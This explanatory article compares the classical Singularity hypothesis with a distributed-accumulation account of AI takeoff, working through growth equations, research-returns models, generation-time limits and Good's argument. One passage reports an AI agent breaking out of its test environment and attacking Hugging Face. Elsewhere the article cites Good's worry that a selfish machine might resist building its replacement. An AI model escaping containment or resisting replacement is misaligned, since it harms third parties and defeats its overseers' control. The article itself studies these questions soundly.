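# The Singularity Hypothesis and Distributed Accumulation: Two Accounts of AI Takeoff

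## Two accounts of how AI could take off

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Some writers, including Fortune (2025), instead use the word for the moment when AI begins to improve itself. Two accounts of takeoff compete. In the older one, the Singularity hypothesis, machines that can design better machines improve themselves at a rising rate, pass beyond human understanding and make the future unpredictable. In the other, intelligence has always grown because many minds accumulated and coordinated their work, and AI will continue that process, perhaps much faster.

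Both accounts allow for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI helps make more capable AI, which then contributes more. A language model that helps engineers write the training software for its successor already takes part in such a loop, even if it never rewrites its own code. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a stricter test. A system has to help build a successor that is better at improving AI, meaning that the successor can make a similar-sized improvement with less effort or a larger one with the same resources. These gains must also continue along a whole sequence of systems. If the loop becomes strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating by itself, the result is an *intelligence explosion*.

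### The classical account

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

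Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, supplied most of the rest of the hypothesis in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected each generation of superhuman minds to create the next "on a still-shorter time scale". He also drew a conclusion Good had not pursued, that the arrival of such minds would be "a point where our models must be discarded". He wrote that he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

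The classical account claims that AI will improve itself rapidly, that the result will surpass human understanding, and that people will lose the ability to predict what comes next. Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. For example, a machine might improve very quickly and still explain itself well enough for people to follow. It is also possible that a slow process would produce a result that nobody understands.

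It also matters how long the rapid growth lasts. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the classical account in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), defines it as the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate until human history reaches a fundamental discontinuity. Its defenders usually have in mind a machine several orders of magnitude more intelligent than an average person. The philosopher David Chalmers, for instance, considers one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A few years of fast progress would not establish the classical account, because the growth has to continue through all of those orders of magnitude.

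### The distributed accumulation account

The rival account has no founding paper or agreed name. "Distributed accumulation" is a label for a family of views from several fields. Some of the people who hold them study how human cultures build up knowledge that no individual could have invented alone. Others are economists who treat technology as the joint product of many researchers, or AI researchers who expect the next advances to come from groups of cooperating systems. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas take this last view in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (2026), where they expect the explosion to be "plural, social" and bound up with people.

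*From Grind to Grasp* summarizes the mechanism these views share. Writing, printing and digital networks preserve knowledge and spread it. More contributors can then work in parallel, and because they share methods and results, each has less work to redo. But new ideas become harder to find as the easy ones run out. Progress speeds up only when the gains from sharing and from having more contributors outweigh the growing effort. The account is about the source of growth and does not predict that takeoff will be slow, because the speed depends on this balance.

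The classical authors also considered the distributed route. Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence, one of which was that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". Vinge also wrote that the Internet, as a combined human and machine tool, might bring on the Singularity "before anything else".

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Much of the disagreement about takeoff is about the shape of the growth curve. A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year. It grows exponentially if it gains the same percentage every year, which makes the doubling time constant. It grows hyperbolically if the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. In the simplest case, doubling the quantity also doubles its percentage growth rate, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before.

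The table follows three quantities that all start at 1 and all reach 2 after a year.

| Growth | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 2 | 1 year | 1 year | 12 months |
| From 2 to 4 | 2 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| From 4 to 8 | 4 years | 1 year | 3 months |
| From 8 to 16 | 8 years | 1 year | 6 weeks |
| From 1 to 1,024, in total | 1,023 years | 10 years | just under 2 years |

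Nobody could tell the three apart from their first doubling. In the hyperbolic column, moreover, the doubling times add up to two years however many doublings there are, so the curve reaches infinity at the end of the second year. That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, and neither of the other columns contains one. (The formulas belong with the growth equation that both accounts share.)

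The word "accelerating" can blur the difference. An exponentially growing quantity accelerates in units added each year, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Exponential growth can also be quite slow. Thorstad points out that intelligence growing by 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and that even doubling every two years, it would take twenty. Most authors who model an intelligence explosion have therefore assumed faster than exponential growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Bostrom calls a takeoff "fast" if it takes minutes, hours or days and "moderate" if it takes months or years, and argues that one of these two is highly likely.

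No physical quantity becomes infinite, so growth that has followed a hyperbolic curve must depart from it before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Thorstad's example is world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026 if the trend continued. The trend did not continue, and the United Nations projection that Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

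There is a further condition, and it bears directly on AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) contains a proof that a mathematical singularity requires growth to compound infinitely many times within a finite period. Suppose that building each new generation of AI takes at least three months, whatever happens. Then only four generations fit into a year, and no improvement per generation, however large, will produce a singularity. The *generation time*, meaning the time from one AI system to the better one it helps build, has to keep shrinking as well. (Growth that fell short of this could still be far too fast for anyone's comfort.)

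### The senses of "singularity"

In futurism, "singularity" usually means the point past which humans cannot foresee events, rather than infinity in finite time. The oldest use that Vinge cites comes from a conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technological progress approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge reads von Neumann as meaning ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Vinge made superhuman intelligence central to the idea, and the now-common meaning came with that change.

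In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted singularity talk into three schools. "Accelerating change" is the thesis that technological progress speeds up further progress along smooth, typically exponential curves, so that one can predict when future inventions will arrive. The "event horizon" is Vinge's thesis that superhuman minds would make the future unpredictable, and the "intelligence explosion" is Good's feedback loop. The three support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Yudkowsky gave the example of someone who extends Moore's Law (the regular doubling of computer hardware's capacity) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to make predictions about the year 2099. Such a forecast is worthless if superhuman minds make the future unpredictable, and the old curve no longer applies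 if they speed up technology. According to the introductory site AISafety.info, the term "singularity" has fallen out of favour among people who work on AI alignment, partly because of such confusions.

The heads of AI companies began using the word "singularity" again in 2026, but loosely. In May, Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, ended a keynote at Google's developer conference by saying that humanity was at "the foothills of the singularity". He takes the word to mean "the era that we're in", according to *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'* (Albergotti, 2026). In an interview for Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he conceded that some of the terms were "a little bit provocative" and said that the aim was to make governments and economists prepare.

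In July, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and Elon Musk wrote on X that "We are in the Singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Much of this talk was a response to an incident in which an agent running on OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the incident was not proof of a singularity, because the models were still pursuing a task that people had set and OpenAI could shut them down. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself, which is closer to Good's idea than to Vinge's.

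Altman's own usage has shifted too. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", but also described progress as "one smooth curve" to which people would keep adapting. By December 2026 he was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", in an interview covered by Stanciuc (2026) in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. The first statement implies that the singularity had begun and the second that it had not, so they are inconsistent under any single definition.

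In 2026, AI was helping to build AI, but people still directed the work. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*, from the same summer, defined full recursive self-improvement as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance, and reported that the industry had not reached it. People still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. In May, Hassabis had called the situation "soft self-improvement", meaning that coding agents were making engineers much more productive. In December, Altman also described full recursive self-improvement as a step that companies had yet to take. This partial automation was a real development, but it fell well short of what Good and Vinge described, and it fits either account.

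### Four questions that divide the accounts

Asking what a person expects to happen is more useful than asking whether they believe in the singularity. The accounts can differ on the shape of the growth curve, where the improvement loop runs, what it improves, and whether humans can still follow what is happening.

The curve may be exponential or hyperbolic, or it may rise steeply and then flatten, and evidence from a short period will rarely settle which. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap on recursive self-improvement, warns that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration, since a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next. In an intermediate case, AI might replace human researchers and make progress several times faster, and progress might then stay at that pace. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar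 and MacAskill, 2025) would still count this as an explosion if progress became fast enough, though the term usually implies self-sustaining acceleration.

The loop could run inside one system, inside one company, or across a whole economy. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three loops by the work that AI takes over. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and training methods, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a leading model. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips, which factories then need many months to adopt and produce in quantity. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build the factories and mine the raw materials, with delays of years. The software loop could run in a single laboratory, while the chip production loop would involve a large part of the world's industry. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had an earlier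 dispute about how local the process would be. As AISafety.info summarises it, Yudkowsky argued for a sudden jump driven by local self-improvement, while Hanson argued for a more gradual and spread-out process.

The two accounts also differ on what improves. Each AI system might become more able, or there might be more systems that run faster and coordinate better. Vinge thought this difference was profound. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life, and he clearly doubted it. A defender of distributed accumulation can reply that dogs are the wrong comparison because they pass on so little of what they learn, and that minds that store and share their results gain far more from extra time and numbers.

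Whether humans can still follow depends only partly on the other three. The strong argument for unpredictability, which Yudkowsky set out in 2007, is that anyone who could predict the chess computer Deep Blue's moves would have to play at Deep Blue's level. This argument applies to a superhuman mind however gradually it developed. People may also have some choice in the matter. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman called in December for a limit on how far AI may outstrip people, so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

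In its purest form, the classical account predicts hyperbolic growth driven by the rising ability of a single system, which humans cannot follow. The purest distributed account predicts steady exponential growth across an economy, driven by numbers and coordination, which people can still follow. These features can also be combined in other ways. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicts a slow, continuous takeoff that still ends in hyperbolic growth, and considers an intelligence explosion "very likely". Of the intelligence explosions that Davidson and colleagues consider, the most widely distributed runs through software, chip design and chip production together. They think it would be the least sudden kind and also the most likely to accelerate.

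The reverse mixture is just as coherent. One laboratory could automate all of its research and make each new model better at research than the last, while the remaining problems became harder at exactly the same pace. The loop would be closed, local and free of human labour, but its models would improve by the same percentage every year.

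## The growth equation behind both accounts

One equation covers both the runaway loop and the laboratory whose models improve by the same percentage every year. It ties the speed at which a technology improves to the level that the technology has already reached:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of technology, or of AI software in particular, and dA/dt is how much A grows per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent p determines how strongly the level of A affects the speed of its growth. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), which falls as A rises if p is below 1, stays constant if p is exactly 1, and rises if p is above 1.

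Suppose that A starts at 1 and that k is 0.7 per year. Three technologies that differ only in p then develop as follows.

| Time | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 year | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2 years | 2.9 | 4.1 | 11 |
| 2.5 years | 3.5 | 5.8 | 64 |
| 2.8 years | 3.9 | 7.1 | 2,500 |
| About 2.9 years | 4.0 | 7.4 | infinite |

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives a formula for the time at which the last column ends. For any p above 1, it is the starting level raised to the power 1 − p, divided by k(p − 1). In the example, this is 1/(0.7 × 0.5), or 2.86 years. If p is 1 or less and k stays bounded, there is no such time.

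In the first column, where p = 0.5, A grows roughly as the square of time and never stops. When modellers write that growth "fizzles out" for p below 1, they mean that the percentage growth rate shrinks.

An exponent above 1 can arise when two ordinary effects multiply each other. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec imagined a world in which humans add to knowledge at a steady pace and computers add to it in proportion to their total power. If each computer's speed rises in proportion to knowledge and the number of computers stays fixed, knowledge grows exponentially. But if the number of computers also rises in proportion to knowledge, their total power rises with the square of knowledge. The exponent is then 2, and there is a singularity.

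In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found a singularity for every exponent above 1, although he had expected milder growth between these two cases. The singularity arrives later as the exponent gets closer to 1. With k = 0.7 and p = 1.01, for instance, it arrives after 143 years. Over the first ten years, such a technology grows about 1,400-fold, compared with 1,100-fold for a true exponential, and few real measurements of technology are good enough to distinguish the two.

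### Research labour and the difficulty of ideas

So far p is a bare number. To explain where it comes from, economists split the feedback into the people who do the research and the ideas they still have to find. The standard form, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995, is the idea-production equation:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant representing each researcher's productivity. The argument depends mostly on the other two symbols.

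The duplication parameter λ measures how much extra progress parallel researchers add. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. If λ is 0.7, they make only about 1.6 times as much, because some of them repeat one another's work or wait for one another's results. Jones assumed that λ is at most 1. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff (1985) guessed that multiplying a large machine's capacity by n should raise its scientific output "by a factor of much more than n", which corresponds to a λ above 1. His reason was that two scientists have to communicate through speech, whereas the parts of one machine could share everything they know. λ also covers much of what the distributed account attributes to good coordination.

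The idea-difficulty parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The percentage growth rate is δL^λ/A^β, so with the same number of researchers, each doubling of A divides that rate by 2^β. At β = 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed research staff can sustain exponential growth. At β = 1, the same staff adds a fixed amount to A each year, so growth is linear. Any β above 0 rules out lasting exponential growth unless L rises.

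The returns ratio r is λ divided by β. It determines how much research labour must grow each time technology doubles to keep the percentage growth rate constant. If r is 1, labour has to double. If r is 2, it needs to grow by only 41 percent, and if r is 0.5, it has to quadruple. Whether growth explodes therefore depends on where the additional labour comes from.

### AI researchers on fixed hardware

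Suppose that AI systems do all the research and that the amount of computing hardware, C, stays fixed. Let A measure how efficiently the software uses that hardware. Doubling A then allows the same chips to run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Putting this into the idea-production equation gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This is the first equation with p = 1 + λ − β. The exponent is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, or equivalently when r is above 1. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*,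 object that it need not follow, because automation replaces the researchers but does not in itself reduce diminishing returns.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but not how quickly it does so. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is also 2, but each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year in both cases, technology reaches infinity after 3.4 years in the first case and 6.3 years in the second.

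Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, run the equation with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of published estimates. (This λ is above 1, as in Solomonoff's account but not Jones's.) The exponent is then 1.39, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, and after nine doublings, or some 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. If continued, the same series reaches infinity at around 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up falls within about two months of the point where the equation must fail. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the weakness, noting that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, and that in reality some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

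The equation L = CA holds neatly only if A means the efficiency of running AI, so that progress yields more researchers of the same quality. If progress yields better researchers instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that research labour still rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable. This assumption may be too cautious, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the efficiency version a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could always work on their own intelligence as well.

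The parameters may also change over time. Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. A higher A affects the speed of research directly, through the difficulty of the remaining ideas, and indirectly, through more capable AI researchers. Growth accelerates while the two effects sum to more than 1. With constant λ and β, this is the same condition as before. But growth could stall if training a model required two processes, each using half of the computing power, and AI could improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated the computing power used by that process, total efficiency would only double. Growth would speed up for a while, perhaps impressively, and then stall.

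### Researchers who come from outside the loop

Research labour L may instead grow at a rate n per year that doesn't depend on A, as when the number of scientists rises with the population. The percentage growth rate of technology is δL^λ/A^β. The numerator grows at λn per year, and the denominator grows at β times the growth rate of A. If technology grows faster than λn/β, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and technology growth slows, while the reverse happens if technology grows more slowly. Technology therefore settles into exponential growth at a rate of λn/β. For example, with n at 2 percent, λ at 0.8 and β at 1.6, technology grows by 1 percent a year for as long as the number of researchers keeps growing at that 2 percent rate.

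Hiring many researchers at once would not change that rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) makes the general point for an economy with capital as well as research, where population growth ultimately drives long-run growth, while saving and research intensity mainly affect levels. In the example above, a one-off tenfold increase in research labour would make progress about six times faster at first. The growth rate would then fall back towards 1 percent, and technology would end up about three times as advanced as it would have been without the increase. A company that replaced its scientists with a much larger AI workforce would get much the same result if that workforce stayed fixed in size and its output did not rise with its own discoveries. The adjustment need not be smooth, since the paper's innovation process can generate instability and cycles without any outside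 shock.

When growth is steady, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of research labour, so Cunningham and colleagues measure r by dividing the growth rate of technology by that of research effort. A long period of steady exponential progress is therefore evidence about whether an explosion would follow if AI took over the research. The inference depends on their assumption that human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing can be combined into one quantity of research effort, which draws on the stock of ideas in the same way whatever its mixture. They do not expect the method to work once recursive self-improvement has pushed progress off its steady path.

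### Technology that feeds more people

In a society whose population is limited by its food supply, better technology supports more people, and more people produce more ideas. The economist Michael Kremer modelled this loop in 1993. In the simplest version, population is proportional to technology, so L = mA, where m is the number of people each unit of technology can support. The algebra is then the same as for AI researchers on fixed hardware, with m in place of C, and p is again 1 + λ − β. If the percentage growth rate is proportional to population, which is roughly what Kremer found over very long periods, p is 2 and growth is hyperbolic.

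Hyperbolic growth is also possible outside the classical account. In Kremer's model, growth comes entirely from more people adding to a common stock of ideas, without anyone redesigning a mind. It is hyperbolic because the number of researchers rises in proportion to the level of technology. When advances in technology stopped bringing proportionally larger populations, world population left the curve that would have become infinite in 2026. Technology no longer determined the supply of labour, and growth became slower than hyperbolic. AIs that do research could restore the link between technology and the number of researchers, because anyone with spare computing power can copy them.

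### Faster than exponential, without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, everything that grows faster than an exponential ends in a singularity. It is tempting to conclude that this holds for all growth, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is largely a correction of that mistake. (Readers who consult it should know that Ord's letter r stands for the exponent called p here. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's r is 1.5, while the returns ratio is 2. Both pass 1 at the same moment, which makes the confusion easy to miss.)

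A power of A is a convenient choice for the feedback, but other functions are possible. More generally, let dA/dt = f(A), where f is any positive function. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up those times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity. If the total is infinite, the singularity never happens. This test is called the Osgood criterion, and Jafari and colleagues also use it.

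If dA/dt = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than exponentially. But the doubling times add up to infinity, so A stays finite at every date and there is no singularity. If A starts at 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. This growth is doubly exponential, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

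| dA/dt | How A grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| √A | as the square of time | no |
| A | exponentially | no |
| A log A | doubly exponentially | no |
| A (log A)² | faster than any hyperbola | yes |
| A^1.001 | hyperbolically | yes |
| A² | hyperbolically | yes |

Moravec had found the same borderline in 2003. A logarithmic factor gave a "vastly fast double exponential", and squaring that factor brought the singularity back. In an exchange that year, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who is closely associated with the singularity, preferred the A log A form because it avoids infinity. This form could plausibly arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the group grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its size. Their joint output is then A log A.

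The zone between exponential growth and a singularity is narrow, though. Ord concedes that a little duplication of effort or a little extra difficulty in finding ideas would push growth outside it, and that on its own the zone would be only an interesting footnote. It becomes wide if we stop treating improvement as continuous.

### Generations that take time

In a differential equation, every gain feeds back into growth immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can contribute to the next. The equation is a good approximation if each of these steps is short, but a much worse one if each takes months.

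Growth can differ greatly depending on whether gains arrive continuously or in steps. Under dA/dt = A², starting from 1, A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the gains instead arrive in generations lasting one unit each, and each generation adds the square of the current level, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and over 3 million. When the continuous curve reaches infinity, the stepwise one has reached 2. The stepwise curve then grows doubly exponentially but remains finite at every date.

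To find out when a singularity remains possible, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* separates what each generation adds from how long it takes. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the generation times, and let the gains be the amounts by which A rises in each generation. The theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, however many there are;
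- the gains add up to infinity.

If the times add up to infinity, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains add up to a finite total, A stays bounded. But if the times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity, infinitely many generations finish by a finite date, and A exceeds every level by then.

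Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, generations last a year, six months, four months, three months and so on. These times shrink towards zero, but so slowly that they add up to infinity, so there is no singularity even if each generation multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth generation instead takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, the times have a finite total while the gains add up to infinity, so there is a singularity. Shortening the loop therefore matters more than enlarging the improvements, at least for whether a singularity occurs.

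### Solomonoff's example, with and without a floor

Solomonoff's 1985 essay illustrates the theorem with the falling cost of computing, which at the time halved about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that an artificial community of computer scientists as large as the human one would double the research workforce, so the cost would halve in two years. As the artificial community grew, the cost would fall faster, and the same money would buy more artificial scientists.

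Two coupled equations described this loop. If a year's spending bought machines equal to the whole human community at the initial price, the artificial community would become infinite after 4.62 years. A tenth of that budget gave 11.11 years and a hundredth gave 21.51, so a hundredfold budget cut made the time less than five times as long. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down, and the essay instead forecast a growth factor of at least 100 over about 11 years.

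In Ord's simplified version, AI does all the work of improving computers, and each doubling of computing speed also doubles the speed of the AI researchers. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year and the fourth three months. The total time approaches 4 years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. The generation times have a finite sum and the gains do not, so both conditions hold.

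If each generation takes at least three months, the first four doublings go as before, and after 3 years and 9 months computing is 16 times as fast as at the start. Every later doubling takes three months, so growth is exponential from then on. At the end of year 4, when the original version reaches infinity, speed is 32 times its starting value. It then doubles four times a year, a 16-fold annual increase, and reaches 512 times its starting value after five years and about 8,200 times after six.

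Real loops probably have such a floor, though this is an empirical question. An AI agent can revise the software tools around it in seconds, but a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades. Ord expects the quick loops to run out of improvements soon if the slow parts stay as they are. Checking each new system may also take longer, since *What Improves, Who Drives It* lists rising validation costs as a possible limit on long-term growth. In the run with λ = 1.40, a floor could matter by the ninth doubling, which takes about 16 days. Training a leading model currently takes about three months, so either several doublings would have to arrive with a single model, or laboratories would have to find improvements that do not need a new training run.

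Even if generation time has a minimum, growth can be faster than exponential if each generation improves by a larger percentage than the last. If the percentage stays constant, the sequence Ord considers most likely has four phases. First, human research produces exponential growth. Automation then shortens the generations, and the growth rate climbs in what would look to an observer at the time like the start of a singularity. When the generations can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at machine speed. Eventually it flattens as the technology approaches some limit.

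Rising growth rates are therefore weak evidence of a singularity. Suppose that some measure of AI grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the rate kept rising in equal steps, the measure would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. Evidence from a short period settles little because both of the theorem's conditions concern the long run.

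Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time, and use "self-sustaining acceleration" for cases where the growth rate rises with the level and no outside input increases. A floor of three months would rule out an intelligence explosion on their strict definition. Most of what people hope or fear from one could still happen with that floor, so the weaker definition is more useful.

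### Putting intelligence on a scale

All of these results assume that A is a number. That is reasonable for a computer's speed or the amount of computing a program needs, but harder to justify for intelligence. Researchers disagree about what to measure, and some, such as François Chollet, think intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, not the skills themselves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds a less familiar problem. Even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems from least to most intelligent, the ranking would not determine how far apart they are.

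Chess shows most clearly how p depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Players' strength is usually given in Elo points, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose a chess program gains 100 points every year. Its Elo rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by 78 percent a year. Both descriptions are correct because Elo measures the logarithm of the odds. In the growth equation, p is 0 if progress is measured in Elo and 1 if it is measured in odds. Anyone who argues that intelligence shows diminishing or accelerating returns has already picked a scale, often without defending it.

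If a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm, so a singularity on one of these scales is also a singularity on the other. The weaker claim that growth is faster than exponential can depend on the scale, because the logarithm of a double exponential is an ordinary exponential.

The condition for accelerating research also does not depend on which of these scales is used to measure capability. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of a system's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. On this scale, a 1 percent gain in training efficiency raises capability by about 6.5 percent. If they had used the exponential of twice the score, the gain would have been 13 percent, but each percent of capability would have added only half as much research effort. The condition uses the product of these two effects, which stays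 the same. So it may be possible to establish that AI research is accelerating itself without deciding how much more intelligent one system is than another.

Other scales have a maximum, so even whether a singularity occurs can depend on the measure. Jafari and colleagues propose a standard unit based on how far a system's error on a set of tests exceeds the lowest possible error. This removes the ambiguity about units, but because no system can do better than the lowest possible error, capability on their scale cannot go to infinity however good the system becomes.

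Conversely, a scale can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Suppose a system makes ten mistakes per 100 hours of work, and its error rate falls by one mistake per 100 hours each month. The average time between mistakes grows hyperbolically, from 10 hours at the start to 20 hours after five months, 100 hours after nine and infinity after ten. At that point the system has merely stopped making mistakes on that kind of work. Ord sees the same risk in the time horizon published by the AI evaluation organisation METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take a human. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test, but the system might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

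## The classical argument for an intelligence explosion

The growth equation shows what happens if better AI speeds up AI research strongly enough, but it gives no reason to expect that it will. The classical argument is an attempt to supply one by reasoning about intelligence itself. I. J. Good (1959) made an early version of it in a lecture at IBM, saying that once a machine was good enough, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". Good expected this to happen suddenly. He thought no mechanical brain would be really useful until it came close to a "critical size", so people would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones. That expectation has not held up, since language models became useful gradually and over many versions. But the argument doesn't depend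 on a sudden start, because it concerns what happens once a machine is good enough to design a better one.

### Good's argument in six steps

The famous version from 1965 takes up two sentences. With the intermediate steps written out, it looks like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design machines better than any human can.
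4. So it can design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine can do the same, and so can each of its successors.
6. So there will "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and machines will leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps are a definition and a truism, and the third follows from them. The fourth needs a further argument, which Chalmers (2010) supplies in *The Singularity*. If humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, then that machine, being a better designer than humans, can design something better than any machine humans can design, and therefore better than itself. This assumes that better machines are possible, because if humans had already built the best possible machine, a better designer could only have built it sooner.

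Step 4 also assumes that a machine that surpasses each human also surpasses its builders collectively. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding follows the software engineer Ramez Naam in pointing out that people already use their latest technology, along with an enormous collection of other tools, to build the next generation of technology. A machine could beat every individual engineer and still be a worse designer than the industry that produced it. A defender can answer that people could run many copies of the machine and give them the same tools, but then the argument relies on the number of copies as well as on their intelligence.

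Step 5 assumes that a more intelligent machine is also a better designer of machines. Even if we grant this, step 6 needs a further assumption about returns. Suppose the best human scores 100 on some scale of intelligence and the first ultraintelligent machine scores 110. It designs a successor that scores 115, which designs one that scores 117.5, and each later gain is half the size of the last. Each machine in this series designs one better than itself, so step 5 holds, yet no machine ever reaches 120. The claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore rests on an unstated assumption that the gains do not shrink like this. It also assumes that the gains come quickly enough, because a series of large gains is not an explosion if each takes much longer than the one before.

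Three years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had used the same word more cautiously. Good wrote that science would "unquestionably" undergo an explosive development once machines reached the level of "the baby Newton and better", and thought that getting there from the level of an ordinary baby would add only a small percentage to the cost. But Good accepted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and thought it only "odds on" that it has none. In a footnote, Good suggested that a brain with too many neurons might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as an oversized company or country can. Good also worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger.

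The best-known conclusion, that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, also depends on the machine being "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Connolly, Althaus and Skipper, *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*), which the explosion itself does not require.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

Chalmers divides the path to superintelligence into stages. "AI" means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" means one at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument has three premises:

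1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

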